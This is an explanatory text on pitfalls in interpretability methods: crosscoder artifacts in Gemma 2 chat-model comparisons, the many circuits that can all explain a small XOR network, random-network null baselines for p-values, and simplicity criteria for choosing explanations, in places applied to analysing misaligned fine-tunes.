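Crosscoders can overfit in a way that matters especially for fine-tuning, because they can make an old concept look new. Researchers treat a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model if its direction in the original model, pᵢ, is close to zero while its direction in the fine-tuned one, qᵢ, is not. Many crosscoders learn with a penalty on

zᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

summed over the latents. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can misclassify a latent.

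The first, complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the original model. Suppose a concept has strength 0.2 there and 1 in the fine-tuned model. Set zᵢ to 1 and the weight of the penalty to 0.4. If x is the length of pᵢ, training minimizes

(0.2 − x)² + 0.4x

and the minimum is at x = 0. For the fine-tuned model it minimizes (1 − x)² + 0.4x, which gives qᵢ a length of 0.8. The latent now seems to belong only to the fine-tuned model, although the original has the same concept at a fifth of the strength.

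In the second, latent decoupling, other latents represent the original model's version of the concept. One shared latent adds zᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖) to the penalty. Two separate latents, one for each model, add the same amount, zᵢ‖pᵢ‖ + zᵢ‖qᵢ‖, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with identical directions but each assigned to a different model.

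They checked for both problems by measuring how well a supposedly new latent could reconstruct the original model's activations. For latent i, they found the multiplier β that minimizes

sum over tokens of ‖βzᵢqᵢ − h‖²

once with h from the original model and once with h from the fine-tuned model. If the first multiplier divided by the second is near 0, the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and if it is near 1, both models use it. Applying the same calculation separately to what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it misses shows which of the two problems occurred.

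In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, a crosscoder with the standard penalty labeled 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the check. Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of text. Splitting a shared concept into two latents uses two of those places, so training favors a single latent. Most of the latents it labeled as specific to the chat model passed the check.

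They also tested whether these latents affect behavior by adding latents to the original model's activations, passing the result through the rest of the chat model, and measuring how much this closed the gap to the chat model's usual output. Of the 3,176 latents ranked most specific to the chat model in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of an answer and the bottom half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

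The fix does not show that chat training created the remaining latents. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned concept from an existing one that now activates on different text.

### Many circuits for one network

An interpretation can pass every test and still be an arbitrary choice among many that pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this for a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

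One study found 85 circuits within a network that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of it. Their neurons could be labeled as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 45,543 ways that matched the activations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. A second search went in the opposite order, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that implement them. A match was perfect if replacing the algorithm's intermediate values and the matching activations in the network always changed both outputs in the same way. There were 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

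The counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in different neurons as a conflicting explanation. Still, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because each task had less of the network to itself. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits.

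Steering vectors have a similar problem, since very different vectors can have similar effects. In either case, when many interpretations fit the same results, the one chosen may fail on untried interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match too. Running a circuit without the rest of the network tests only behavioral faithfulness.

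More varied interventions can rule out circuits that reproduce a behavior but are incomplete. Suppose neurons A and B both copy an input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the behavior, and neither can be made smaller. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only B does not predict. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, so only the circuit with both neurons passes all the tests.

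### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, a standard analysis found brain regions that responded to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs an equivalent check. The researcher runs the whole method on B networks that lack the mechanism in question, such as copies with random weights, and calculates

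p = (1 + number of these networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With B = 99, p is 1/100 = 0.01 if no random network matches the real score, 5/100 = 0.05 if four do, and 31/100 = 0.31 if thirty do. Adding 1 counts the real network among the possible results of chance, so p is never zero.

Comparing a model with randomized copies of itself can change how a result is interpreted. In one experiment, classifiers read the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT, an older language model. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomized copies of BERT. The words of a review carry much of its sentiment, and some of that information survives random processing. When the classifiers identified parts of speech instead, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomized copies.

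Fully random weights are a poor comparison for fine-tuning, because a random network cannot write a coherent answer of any kind. The question is whether a method finds more in a misaligned fine-tune than it would in a fine-tune without the relevant change. Three comparisons suit that question better:

- Fine-tunes on harmless data with the same topic, format and length show whether any similar training would give the same result. With 19 of them, the smallest possible p is 0.05.
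- Shuffling the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" among the answers and computing the direction again shows whether any split of the answers would produce one. This is cheap because the researcher can reuse stored activations.
- Random weight changes of the same rank and size show whether any disturbance of the original model would do.

Researchers have to repeat the selection in whichever comparison they use. If they chose the best of 1,000 latents in the misaligned model, they must also choose the best of 1,000 in each comparison model. In the example with inert latents, many of those selected latents would also score about 20%, so p would be large.

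A small p-value for one interpretation doesn't rule out others. Two incompatible circuits could both get p = 0.01, because the test doesn't compare them with each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that pass.

### How much simplicity helps

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three senses in which an explanation can be simple: it has few parts, it takes few bits to state given what is already known, or a short program could generate it.

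Counting parts and counting bits can rank the grains differently. One direction has the fewest parts, but with 5,120 entries of 16 bits each, it takes about 82,000 bits to write down. Picking one latent from OpenAI's dictionary of 2.1 million takes only 21 bits, because 2²¹ is about 2.1 million. Picking three of the 368 attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir searched takes 23 bits. At the finest grain, picking 800,000 weights out of 8 billion takes about 12 million bits.

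The number of bits is a rough guide to the risk of overfitting, because a search with more possible results has more chances to find one that fits by luck. But it overstates the risk for the average difference, which follows from a formula once the researcher has chosen the prompts. It also understates the risk for the latent, because it treats the dictionary as already known.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves

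log(accuracy) − complexity

If complexity is measured in bits, adding a latent from OpenAI's dictionary is worthwhile only if it makes the observed data more than 2²¹ times as probable. Over 1,000 answers, that means making each answer only about 1.5% more probable on average. SAE explanations can fail this standard because some latents barely affect the model's output, so researchers can add or drop them without changing any prediction.

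Simplicity does not always settle the choice between explanations. A circuit containing only A is as simple as one containing only B, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparse circuits still left more than one explanation in their networks.

An explanation that uses a single direction has fewer chances to fit noise, but that direction can combine several features. For example, a direction halfway between villainy and sarcasm does not distinguish the two. If a fine-tune raises both equally on every prompt, splitting the direction would add complexity without improving accuracy, and new answers from the same model would not reveal the mixture. Detecting it requires a model fine-tuned on different data, and several misalignment directions have failed to transfer in tests of that kind.
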